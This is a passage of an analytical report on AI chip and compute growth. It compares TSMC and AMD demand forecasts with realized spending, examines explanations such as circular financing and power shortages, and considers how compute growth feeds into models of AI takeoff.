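TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) shows how this happened. TSMC couldn't package enough AI chips, but it planned to keep that year's capital spending near the low end of its $32 to $36 billion range. The rest of the chip market was slumping, and TSMC expected total revenue to fall by about 10%. Mark Liu, then its chairman, said the "short-term frenzy" over AI could not be extrapolated to the long term. Wei said TSMC could make enough logic wafers. He planned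 to double packaging capacity in 2024 and expected the shortage to ease toward the end of that year.

Packaging capacity grew 2.6-fold by the end of 2024, more than the supplier had planned. The largest chip designers were using nearly all of it, and the supplier still couldn't fill its orders, so it had underestimated demand.

Suppliers may build too little even when they forecast correctly, which weakens this argument. An empty factory is very expensive, and Wei said in January 2026 that investing carelessly would be "a big disaster to TSMC". A shortage can also be very profitable, and Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. Still, a company that foresaw the demand and chose to build too little would have no reason to keep raising its forecasts.

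### AMD's forecasts of the accelerator market

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, has made several forecasts of world spending on AI accelerators. In June 2023 she expected the market to grow from about $30 billion that year to more than $150 billion in 2027. In December 2023 she raised those figures to $45 billion and more than $400 billion. In October 2024 she forecast $500 billion for 2028. By July 2026 she expected $1.4 trillion in 2030, after growth of 45% a year from 2025, according to 金融界's *AMD预计2030年AI加速器市场规模达1.4万亿美元，发布多款数据中心新品，披露AI合作进展* (2026).

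The table compares the first three forecasts with Epoch AI's estimate that buyers spent $196 billion in 2025. It assumes steady growth between the years Su gave and uses her December 2023 starting point for the October 2024 forecast.

| Forecast made | Forecast | Implied spending in 2025 | Actual spending relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $150 billion in 2027 | $67 billion | 2.9x |
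| December 2023 | $400 billion in 2027 | $134 billion | 1.5x |
| October 2024 | $500 billion in 2028 | $118 billion | 1.7x |

Su's 2026 forecast implies a market of about $218 billion in 2025. By that measure, her earlier forecasts were even further off.

Su's latest forecast may already be too low for its first year. Growth of 45% from $218 billion gives $316 billion for 2026. Buyers spent about $255 billion in the first nine months and are on course to spend roughly $360 billion by the end of the year if Nvidia meets its revenue forecast. The 45% is a five-year average, so faster growth in the first year doesn't yet show that the forecast for 2030 is wrong.

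AMD sells accelerators and benefits when investors expect a large market, so its forecasts should, if anything, have been too high. They were too low instead, which is good evidence that demand surprised even the people promoting the market.

### TSMC's forecasts of AI revenue

TSMC is a better test because it decides how many factories to build. In July 2023, it estimated that AI processors for servers brought in about 6% of its revenue. It expected this revenue to grow at close to 50% a year for five years and reach a low-teens percentage of its total revenue.

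Those two numbers are inconsistent. Growth of 50% a year for five years would multiply AI revenue by 7.6. If TSMC's total revenue grew 15% to 20% a year, as it planned, AI's share would reach 18% to 23%, much larger than the share the company announced.

In TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024), Wei raised the expected share to over 20% by 2028. Nine months later he forecast growth of more than 40% a year from a much higher base, according to TrendForce. Fortune (2025) reported that he expected AI sales to double that year. In January 2026 he raised his growth forecast to between the mid and high 50s in percent a year.

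| Forecast made | Forecast for AI revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Close to 50% a year for five years, to a low-teens share of revenue | Tripled in 2024, to a mid-teens share |
| April 2024 | More than double in 2024, then 50% a year, to over 20% of revenue by 2028 | Tripled in 2024; high-teens share in 2025 |
| January 2025 | Double in 2025; over 40% a year from 2024 to 2029 | About 1.6x in 2025 |
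| January 2026 | Mid-to-high 50s percent a year from 2024 to 2029 | Too early, but probably low |

Six percent of TSMC's 2023 revenue was about $4 billion. Quartr's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSM) Q4 2024 earnings summary* (2026) gives total revenue of $90 billion for 2024, so a mid-teens share was about $13.5 billion. A high-teens share of 2025's $122 billion was about $22 billion. The 2023 forecast of 50% annual growth implied $9.4 billion for 2025, less than half the actual figure.

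The forecast for 2025 alone was too high. Wei expected a doubling, but growth was at most about 1.8x, based on the most favorable rounding of the shares TSMC reports. Supply may have been the reason, since the packaging lines that Blackwell needs were still short of capacity that year. Timing could also have contributed. Epoch AI estimates that the largest designers' spending on logic and packaging more than doubled in 2025, but it counts parts in the year the finished chips shipped, and TSMC had made many of those parts in 2024.

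TSMC still raised its long-run growth forecast after that miss, from 40% a year to 57%, which increases expected AI revenue in 2029 by about three-quarters. Wei said that cloud companies were asking TSMC directly for capacity, although they weren't its immediate customers. When an analyst asked for a new growth rate in July 2026, he said only that growth was "stronger than what we said before". In October he said the January rate "probably will be higher", according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

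Higher prices explain only part of this growth. TrendForce reported in May 2026 that TSMC expects demand for AI accelerator wafers to grow 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, or about 1.8x a year.

TSMC's total revenue forecasts also suggest that supply is more flexible than it looks. In January 2026, TSMC expected revenue to grow by close to 30% that year. By October it expected 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The difference is about $17 billion. TSMC can't build a factory in nine months, so it ran its existing factories harder and converted 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer production. MacroMicro's *What You Should Know* also credits price increases on advanced wafers, which took effect early in the year.

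Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the forecasts were too low because demand was higher than expected. Supply limits explain why the unexpected demand in 2026 mainly raised prices and lengthened waiting times instead of increasing shipments.

### Circular financing

A skeptic could reply that much of this demand isn't real because it comes from circular financing, in which a supplier lends to its customers or invests in them, and they spend the money on its products. Nvidia has backed loans to AI startups that buy its chips. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said TSMC has no such arrangements with its customers' customers.

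Nvidia's sales figures put a rough limit on the effect of supplier financing. Smaller customers, which are most likely to need a supplier's help with financing, accounted for more than half of the growth in Nvidia's data-center revenue in the year to October 2026. If their purchases had not grown, that revenue would have risen by about half instead of doubling.

This limit isn't absolute, since hyperscalers also buy chips to rent to AI startups that they or Nvidia have funded. Wei said in January that he had asked all the large cloud companies for evidence that AI was helping their business, and had checked their finances and found them "very rich". This shows that the cloud companies could pay, but reveals little about whether the startups renting from them could keep paying.

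Circular financing would not change the result of the price-and-quantity test, because purchases made with borrowed money still count as demand. But it does make that demand easier to reverse, because orders could fall if lenders pulled back, even if people were using AI as much as before.

### Double orders

Buyers who fear a shortage could also make demand look larger than it is by over-ordering. The previous chip shortage, in 2021 and 2022, ended with customers cutting orders to work through their inventories, which caused much of TSMC's slump in 2023.

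Wei told analysts in July 2026 that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive is aggressive. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of total demand and checks whether customers' data centers and racks will be ready for the chips.

Double orders can inflate an order book without adding to shipments, because a buyer can cancel the extra order. But the forecasts in this comparison were wrong about chips that customers had received and paid for. Customers could still have accepted chips they didn't need, and brokers saw signs that some AI startups had committed to too many servers. But if surplus chips had been common, their owners would have tried to rent them out, and rents would not have risen through most of 2026. The large stocks of unsold Nvidia chips in 2025 had a different cause, since most of those chips were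 meant for China.

### Chips waiting for power

A shortage of powered buildings could distort the test's result. Customers rent GPUs that are already running, so rents could rise because too few buildings have electricity, even if plenty of chips are in storage. Microsoft was short of powered buildings in late 2025.

The prices of memory and advanced wafers rose in 2026, though, which suggests that power wasn't the main limit. If it were, companies would be less willing to pay for chips they couldn't use, and the prices of chips and their components should fall. Wei said the cloud companies had told him that they started planning their power supply five or six years earlier. The cloud companies have a reason to sound ready, since TSMC might otherwise give the wafers to someone else. Wallstreetcn reported that by October 2026 TSMC was sending its own teams to check construction and power at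 US data centers, and that TSMC called the results good.

Power is still a constraint in some places. S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) lists power and cooling among the bottlenecks, along with memory and flash storage. One company can be short of buildings while another is short of chips.

### What to expect through 2028

If supply limits shipments, investment should gradually raise that limit. TSMC expects its output of 2-nanometer wafers to more than double in 2027. It also plans to start 3-nanometer production at new factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan in 2027 and 2028. Buyers who can't get enough chips today would buy the extra output, so shipments would rise and rents would fall toward cost, as they did in 2024. The memory shortage, which SK Hynix expects to last until 2030, could delay this.

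If demand keeps exceeding expectations, shipments will beat the forecasts again and rents will stay high despite the new factories. If demand instead falls short, shipments and rents will both come in below expectations, which hasn't happened in any year since the boom began.

A reversal could happen much faster than an expansion, because customers can cut new orders within a quarter, while factories that TSMC started in 2026 will keep opening until the end of the decade. Analysts' average estimate is that TSMC's capital spending will rise from $60–64 billion in 2026 to $75 billion in 2027, which would make a later surplus larger. Long-term contracts like SK Hynix's would slow the fall in shipments, and rents would probably fall first.

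Forecasters disagree widely about demand. S&P Global expects revenue from all AI infrastructure, including networking, storage and software, to grow 28% a year from 2025 and reach $1.2 trillion in 2030, less than Su expects for accelerators alone. If accelerator spending grew at that rate, it would reach about $320 billion in 2027, less than buyers are on course to spend in 2026. S&P Global had just raised its total for the rest of the decade by 25%, mainly because suppliers kept beating their own guidance and AI companies raised more money than expected.

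Falling rents could fit either explanation. If B300 rents fell toward the owners' break-even price while shipments kept growing, supply would be catching up. Demand would have reversed if rents fell below that price and Nvidia's shipments fell too. Wei expects demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, but he told analysts he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then.

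## Why compute growth may slow after 2030

Even if demand stays as strong as Wei expects until 2030, spending can't keep growing at its recent pace for long after that, because it would take up too large a share of the world economy. Buyers are on course to spend about $360 billion on accelerators in 2026, nine times as much as in 2023. That is only 0.3% of world output, so there is room for more growth. Another ninefold increase would bring spending to 2.6% of this year's output, but a second would bring it to 24%.

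### When chip spending would reach 2%, 5% and 10% of world output

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of $126 trillion in 2026 and $158 trillion in 2031, before adjusting for inflation. That implies growth of 4.7% a year from 2027 on. The table extends output at that rate and shows the first year in which accelerator spending would exceed each share of it.

| Growth of chip spending | 2% of output | 5% of output | 10% of output |
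|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28x a year (S&P Global's forecast for AI infrastructure) | 2036 | 2041 | 2044 |
| 1.45x (AMD's forecast) | 2032 | 2035 | 2037 |
| 1.7x (recent growth of hyperscaler capex) | 2031 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 1.9x (chip spending in 2026) | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |

Nobody knows how high the ceiling on compute is, but at the faster growth rates its height has little effect on when compute reaches it. If compute grows 1.7x to 1.9x a year, it would reach a ceiling twice as high only 14 to 17 months later.

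Chips are also only part of the cost. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that total AI capital spending would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost three times what buyers spend on accelerators. If that ratio held, total AI capital spending would exceed 5% of world output when chip spending reached 2%, and a quarter of world output when chip spending reached 10%. Josh You adds that capital spending already consumes most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the build-out, so it could grow much faster only with outside funding or much more AI revenue.

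Once the share of economic output spent on AI accelerators stops rising, spending can grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grows about 3% a year in real terms and computing power per dollar improves 1.4x a year, buyers could add about 1.45x as much computing power each year as the year before.

Spending might also fall rather than level off. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the IMF's October forecasts assume the boom in AI demand will moderate. The IMF also warned that AI investment could slow abruptly if profits disappoint, which would lower share prices and make borrowing harder, according to *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (中国证券报, 2026).

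### Nesov's slowdown in training compute

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, applied the same reasoning to the largest training systems. GPT-4 was trained in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s. The frontier systems of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s, and Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwells in 2026. On these figures, 16-bit computing power grows about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55x a year.

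Much of that growth comes from higher spending. The 2024 systems cost $4 billion to $5 billion each, and Nesov estimated Abilene's cost at $22 billion to $28 billion. At the same pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov called "borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably couldn't happen unless AI had become far more capable by then. If funding stopped growing, compute would grow only as price-performance improved, by about 1.4x a year. The compute of training systems would have grown 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but would take until about 2050 to grow another 2,000-fold.

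A commenter who used the same growth factors as Dean's forecast thought 1.4x a year was too low. Multiplying 1.3x for chip production by 1.2x for computing power per unit of silicon area gives 1.56x a year. Profit margins could explain some of the gap, since Nvidia would have to cut prices if its customers stopped raising their budgets. Nesov replied that margins make up at most about 60% of a system's cost, so removing them would shorten the 22 years by less than three. But he accepted that spending by the largest companies would probably keep growing at around 10% a year on average, which raises total growth to about 1.55x a year and brings the date forward to 2045. He expected growth to be uneven, with a painful contraction in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower base.

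The 1.4x figure could also be too high. Another commenter pointed out that chip designers fund research from sales, so flat spending on chips could mean flat research budgets and much slower improvement. The recent record is inconclusive. H100e per dollar improved 1.45x a year from 2023 to 2025 but only about 1.1x in 2026, and much of the 2025 gain came from smaller markups, which can't keep shrinking.

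Nesov's newer estimates start lower and put the slowdown later. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, he guessed in the autumn of 2026 that that year's models used about 10²⁷ operations on 300 megawatts, a quarter of what he had thought Abilene would make possible. For 2031 he suggested 2 × 10²⁹ operations on 10 gigawatts, or growth of 2.9x a year from 2026. He expects growth to slow sooner in the size of models that the hardware can serve. He roughly estimates that this size grew tenfold from 2025 to 2026, and that the next two tenfold increases will take two years and then four.

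### Longer lead times

Well before spending reaches any ceiling, Epoch AI argues, it will slow down because larger projects take longer. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once when they don't know what it will earn. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next one. Each step takes longer than the last because it requires something bigger to be built:

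| Developer's investment in computing | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

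Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. When Epoch AI wrote this, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power, and that amount was growing 2.2x a year. It would reach $1 trillion around 2030 without delays, but Epoch AI projects that delays would push this to 2035.

That five-year delay depends heavily on investors waiting for the results of each round of investment before making the next. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold steps, so adding a year for each would move the date only to about 2032. The rest of the delay comes from letting the added time accumulate, as it would if investors waited between rounds. So far they haven't waited. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the previous year's amount. Epoch AI also acknowledges that some projects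 go much faster than usual, such as xAI's first Colossus data center, which took 122 days to build.

The argument looks stronger for chip factories. TSMC estimates that building a factory and ramping up production takes about as long as the last row of the table shows, and no customer has found a way to avoid that wait.

### Taking a larger share of existing chips

AI developers' computing power can grow faster than the world's stock of chips for a while, because they use only part of that stock. By You's estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the computing power running at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about 4x a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In You's illustration, two companies that start with 20% of the world's computing power and keep outgrowing the stock by that margin would have 40% after two and a half years and about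 80% within five.

The two companies could run out of room to gain share sooner, because the world's stock of accelerators is now growing more slowly. It is on course to grow about 2.3x in 2026. If it kept growing at that rate and the two companies kept quadrupling their compute each year, they would reach 80% of the stock in two and a half years, around the middle of 2028.

After that, developers' computing power could keep growing 4x a year only if the whole build-out did too. You says capex would have to more than double every year. With price-performance improving 1.3x a year, it would have to roughly triple. From You's figure of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, capex would reach about $9.5 trillion in 2029, or 6.5% of world output. You concludes that this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

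OpenAI's plans suggest that its growth will slow. The company had 1.9 gigawatts of compute capacity at the end of 2025 and expected "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which You reads as perhaps 12. Wccftech's *OpenAI To Scale-Up AI Compute Capacity To A Whopping 30GW By 2030* reports a target of 30 gigawatts for 2030. Growth in power would drop from about 2.5x a year through 2027 to less than 1.4x a year after that. However, companies often revise such targets, and OpenAI's have been rising.

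### What slower shipments do to the stock

The stock keeps growing for years after shipments slow. In the table below, every chip lasts exactly four years and shipments double every year through 2030, which is roughly what AMD's spending forecast implies if price-performance improves 1.4x a year. The columns show the growth of the working stock under four assumptions about shipments after 2030.

| Year | Shipments keep doubling | Shipments grow 1.4x a year | Shipments stay flat | Shipments halve, then stay flat |
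|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 2.0x | 1.7x | 1.5x | 1.2x |
| 2032 | 2.0x | 1.5x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 2033 | 2.0x | 1.5x | 1.1x | 1.0x |
| 2034 | 2.0x | 1.4x | 1.0x | 0.8x |

Even if shipments halved in 2031, the world's stock of working accelerators would still grow that year and would not shrink until 2034.

Retirements have little effect on the working stock while shipments grow 2.5x a year, but a large effect at 1.4x. The share of cumulative deliveries more than four years old would then be 1.4⁻⁴, or 26%, by the formula for old chips. Ignoring retirements would overstate the working stock by 35%. Owners would retire 14% of the stock each year instead of 4%, and about a quarter of new chips would only replace old ones. These figures apply after a long period of 1.4x growth. In the example above, the share of old chips would be only 7% at the end of 2031 and would reach 20% in 2035, because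 so many of the chips would date from the boom.

The disagreement about how long chips last would also matter more if shipments grew more slowly. If accelerators last six years instead of four, the working stock is 2% larger when shipments grow 2.5x a year, 17% larger at 1.4x, and 50% larger when shipments are flat. Owners have less reason to replace a working chip when new ones are only slightly better, so slower progress in chip design would probably lengthen the lives of installed chips.

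### Could spending and production keep accelerating?

AI companies might earn enough to justify spending far more than any industry has before. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. Earlier estimates of what the industry could afford now look too low. Bain warned in *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) that new data centers could require $500 billion a year, and that companies' savings from AI would fall far short of that even if aggressively reinvested. A year later, just four companies planned capital spending of as much as $740 billion, although those budgets cover more than AI.

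But an industry spending 5% of world output in 2031 would spend nearly $8 trillion a year, and its revenue would eventually have to reach a similar scale. The IMF's scenario with high returns on AI investment raises world output by only 0.6% above its main forecast by 2029, or about $0.9 trillion. If chip spending grew 1.7x a year, it would reach about $1.8 trillion in 2029. The comparison is rough, because AI companies can also take revenue from other businesses without adding to output, and the main forecast already includes some gains from AI. Still, the IMF's optimistic scenario falls far short of the economic transformation that You thinks continued scaling would need.

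Some economic models imply that much more investment would be optimal. In Epoch AI's GATE model, the optimal immediate investment in AI is $25 trillion, about a fifth of a year's world output. Epoch AI calls that result dubious, partly because the model doesn't properly represent the time it takes to build things.

On the supply side, accelerators used only about a tenth of the world's 3- and 5-nanometer wafers in 2025, so chipmakers could shift many more wafers to them from phones and PCs. This is another one-time gain. If accelerators' wafer use kept doubling every year, it would reach about 80% of 2025 output in 2028. After that, production could grow only as fast as chipmakers added factories and designers got more computing power from each wafer.

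A lack of money probably wouldn't prevent chipmakers from building more factories. Nvidia's 2025 earnings could have paid for the last three years of TSMC's capital spending, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. TSMC could therefore expand much faster if its customers shared the risk, as some have offered to do with SK Hynix. But factories started in 2027 would not reach full output until 2030 to 2032.

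AI could also speed up chip design and factory construction, a possibility that matters greatly for models of takeoff. Better designs would probably help first, because they raise the computing power of each wafer without requiring a new factory. Epoch AI thinks robots might shorten construction too, but calls this very speculative.

### Projections for 2030 and 2031

Most published projections beyond 2029 include a slowdown. The most detailed comes from *Europe 2031*, a 2026 scenario about Europe's position in AI. It projects about 370 gigawatts of AI data-center capacity in 2031, up from roughly 30 at the start of 2026. In the scenario, annual growth falls from 2.2x to 1.25x, mainly because chipmakers don't have enough extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips.

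The scenario assumes that the world will have about 700 EUV machines by 2031, enough to make AI chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 on if they made nothing else. Adding 340 gigawatts would take about 40% to 44% of that capacity. Accelerators' share of advanced wafers was far smaller in 2025, so even this slower path requires a large shift of wafer production toward AI.

*Europe 2031* builds on work by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In 2025 the group expected 435 gigawatts by 2030, but it has since lowered that figure to 300, according to an earlier draft of the *Europe 2031* forecast. The group's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, describes what governments should do to delay superintelligence, so its path for computing isn't a forecast.

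McGeady, Harithas and Smith calculate in *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* that production of leading-edge GPUs would have to grow 72% to 96% a year from 2025 to meet a projected need for 80 to 160 million in 2030. They cite estimates that supply could grow 30% to 100% a year, the same range that Epoch AI used in 2024, so meeting the higher target would require growth near the top of that range.

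| Projection | For | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024), implied | End of 2029 | 390 million H100e |
| AI Futures Project (2025) | 2030 | 435 GW |
| AI Futures Project (2026) | 2030 | 300 GW |
| *Europe 2031* (2026) | 2031 | 370 GW |
| McGeady and colleagues | 2030 | 80–160 million GPUs needed |
| AMD (2026) | 2030 | $1.4 trillion spent on accelerators |

Gigawatts are hard to convert to H100e this far ahead because the conversion depends on how efficient chips become. At the efficiency of the chips delivered by the end of 2025, 300 gigawatts would run about 240 million H100e. If the average chip became 28% more efficient every year for five years, the same power would run about 810 million. Epoch AI's older projection falls between the two, so the lower forecasts of electrical power don't necessarily mean less computing power.

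If the stock grew 1.25x a year in gigawatts, with the same gain in efficiency, it would still grow 1.6x a year in H100e. That is close to the 1.55x from the debate over Nesov's essay and the 1.45x implied by a constant share of world output. The three estimates share some assumptions about chip improvement, but the first starts from a limit on machines, the second from company budgets and the third from the size of the economy.

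### Early signs of a slowdown

A slowdown would show up late in the size of the stock, which would still grow by almost half in the first year of flat shipments. TSMC's capital spending is a much earlier sign. Analysts expect it to grow about 20% in 2027, after about 50% in 2026. If spending keeps growing that slowly, accelerator production can double each year only if TSMC shifts wafers from other products, and growth should slow once few wafers are left to shift.

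As a slowdown approaches, Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers and TSMC's orders for packaging tools should weaken before shipments do. Both were still rising in 2026. Rental prices for accelerators would then help show whether supply or demand caused the slowdown.

The most important number for You's argument is the share of the world's computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use. If that share passes half while the world's stock is growing only 2x a year, the two companies could keep quadrupling their computing power annually for less than one more year.

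## Hardware inputs in models of AI takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to automating nearly all of it. Models of takeoff usually combine hardware and software in one quantity, effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. If new algorithms need a tenth as many operations as 2020 algorithms for the same result, each operation counts as ten. The growth rate a modeler assumes for chips therefore affects the projected date of full automation.

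### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff as the number of years between two milestones: AI good enough to take over 20% of cognitive tasks with little extra work, and AI good enough to take over all of them. His best guess is that training the second kind of AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, but he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He then simulates how fast the largest training run grows:

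effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × world spending on computing × largest run's share

The last three factors are the hardware inputs. Davidson treats world spending as the number of chips and operations per dollar as the speed of each chip, which leaves out changes in price. He expects all three to grow faster after a "wake-up", when companies and governments realize how much AI could be worth. In the model, this happens once AI can automate about 6% of tasks.

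Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* estimates growth in the number of chips by averaging three rough guides: TSMC's revenue growth, wartime munitions production and the time needed to build a chip factory. The average is 1.25x a year, and Davidson would be surprised by less than 1.1x or more than 1.5x. In the report, growth stops when the world spends 10% of its output on computing.

Operations per dollar depend on research. From 2006 to 2022, GPU operations per dollar doubled 5.2 times for each doubling of the total ever spent on semiconductor research. Davidson expects annual research spending to grow about 19% a year after the wake-up, up from 4–5%. But because the total includes decades of earlier spending, its annual growth takes about eight years to reach 10%. Operations per dollar therefore improve about 1.3x a year at first and could eventually improve 2.4x a year.

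In Davidson's model, the largest training run's share of the world's computing can rise to about 10% of a year's total, for example by using 30% of all chips for four months. In 2022 the share was about 0.01%. Davidson suggests in one place that it could grow tenfold every two years, or about 3.2x a year, but his central estimate is 2.1x a year.

The table sets these values beside the realized figures.

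| Input | Davidson | Realized |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip market at the start | About $20 billion a year | $39 billion in 2023 |
| World computing at the start | 2 × 10²⁸ operations a year, or 640,000 H100e at 16 bits | Roughly 500,000 H100e at the end of 2022 |
| Largest run | 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 2022 | About 10²⁷ in 2026 (Nesov's guess) |
| Growth in chips | 1.25x a year | Spending grew 2.2x a year from 2023 to 2025 and 1.9x in 2026 |
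| Growth in operations per dollar | 1.3x a year, rising slowly to 2.4x | 1.45x a year from 2023 to 2025, 1.1x in 2026 |
| Growth in the largest run's share | 2.1x a year | About 1.8x a year from 2022 to 2026 |

Davidson's starting values were about right, though his figure for world computing was partly lucky, because it includes gaming GPUs. His growth rate for operations per dollar was also reasonable, since the realized average from 2023 to 2026 was about 1.3x a year.

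Davidson's large error was in the number of chips. He cited extrapolations in which the AI chip market grew 15-fold by 2030, to about $300 billion. Buyers are on course to spend more than that in 2026. He knew that the market was already growing faster than his growth figure of 1.25x, but gave this little weight because he thought AI chips were probably displacing other products rather than adding capacity. AI chips then displaced other products much more than he expected, but still used only about a tenth of advanced logic wafers in 2025.

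His 1.25x could still be right for the years after that reserve runs out. It is also the rate Dean expects for chip production after 2027, when wafers become scarce. Replacing it with 2.2x for every year would correct the figures for past years but probably overstate growth in the 2030s.

Automation feeds back into research and spending on chips. At each step, the simulation uses the size of the largest training run to determine which tasks AI can do. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles research output. Output could rise as much as eightfold if the AIs do far more of their half than people did. The gain from automation multiplies the gain from human investment, so if each doubles research output, the total quadruples. The simulation applies the same calculation to the whole economy, where automation raises world output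 and, with it, spending on chips. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets this out as three linked production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research.

In the full model, crossing the 10,000-fold gap takes about 12 years without automation and about five with it. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The growth rate of chips is not among the seven inputs he lists as affecting takeoff speed most. The first two on that list are how much compute full automation requires and how large the gap is.

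### GATE and the AI Futures Model

Davidson assumes a growth path for investment. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner chooses it by dividing the world's income each year among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware and research to maximize the value of consumption over time. The supply of chips is then a result of the model, because more automation raises output, which pays for more chips.

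*GATE* limits how quickly the planner buys computing capital mainly through an adjustment cost. The faster the planner expands this capital, the less capacity each extra dollar adds. The model also includes physical limits on hardware efficiency and energy. Adjustment costs are a crude substitute for construction times, because a factory that takes three years to build produces nothing in the first two, however much the planner spends. This is partly why the planner's immediate investment in the model is an implausible $25 trillion. An optional setting makes investors uncertain about what AI will be able to do, which leads them to invest more gradually.

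AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead takes the growth of computing as given. It allows for a slowdown caused by limits on chips, energy or investment, but does not include any speedup of chip design or production by AI. It predicts when AI could do all of a leading company's coding, then all of its research, and finally when superintelligence would arrive.

| Model | Supply of chips | Limit on fast expansion | Delays |
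|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Grows at set rates, plus feedback from automation | The rates themselves and a cap on spending | Between hardware research and new chips |
| GATE | Planner decides | Rising cost of faster expansion | No proper construction times |
| AI Futures Model | Forecast supplied from outside | Built into that forecast | Built into that forecast |

According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's older model predicted full automation in 2040 with his preferred settings, but predicts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s with current data. The shift is due partly to better data on computing and partly to faster progress in algorithms. GATE predicts full automation in 2034.

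Revisions to the newer model have had less to do with hardware. Its forecast for fully automated coding was three to five years later than that of the model behind AI 2027, mainly because it models the automation of research differently. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, then moved his median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added ways to estimate the effective compute needed for the milestone, using AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their work. The growth of computing still affects how soon the model reaches that level.

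### The leading developers' share

A takeoff forecast also needs the share of the world's stock that one developer can use, since no company trains a model on all of it. Dean projected that the largest two or three developers would each have 15–20% of the stock by the end of 2027, up from 5–10% in early 2025. The more detailed breakdown puts only OpenAI and Google in that range.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the end of 2025. The table divides these estimates by the 20.5 million H100e delivered by then, because Dean's shares are also shares of total production.

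| Developer | Dean's share, end of 2024 | Used at end of 2025, million H100e (90% range) | Share, end of 2025 | Dean's projected share, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 8.5% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 6% | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 7.7% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 5.8% | 11% |
| Meta's AI lab | 4% | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 4.9% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 2% | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 3.0% | 12% |
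| All five | 21% | 6.1 | 30% | 65% |

OpenAI is close to Dean's path. Its computing power grew 4.5-fold in 2025, as the world's stock grew 3.1-fold and OpenAI's share of it grew 1.5-fold. Dean had assumed that the leading company's share would grow 1.5-fold a year. If OpenAI's share keeps growing at the same rate, it will be just under 20% at the end of 2027.

SpaceXAI looks least likely to get there. Its share would have to double each year, and SpaceX has been renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

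The estimates vary in reliability. The one for OpenAI is based on power figures that the company disclosed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the one for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. For Google DeepMind, Epoch had to guess what fraction of Google's running chips the lab uses, and gives a range of 32% to 67%. The same page estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, well below Dean's 360,000.

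If the five developers reach 65%, they can together gain at most another factor of 1.5, even if nobody else uses any AI chips.

### How much sooner a threshold arrives

Dean forecast growth of 2.25x a year for the stock, which then tripled in 2025. The effect of such differences on a forecast is easy to calculate if a milestone needs a fixed amount of computing. At a growth factor of g a year, multiplying computing by F takes

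years = ln F ÷ ln g

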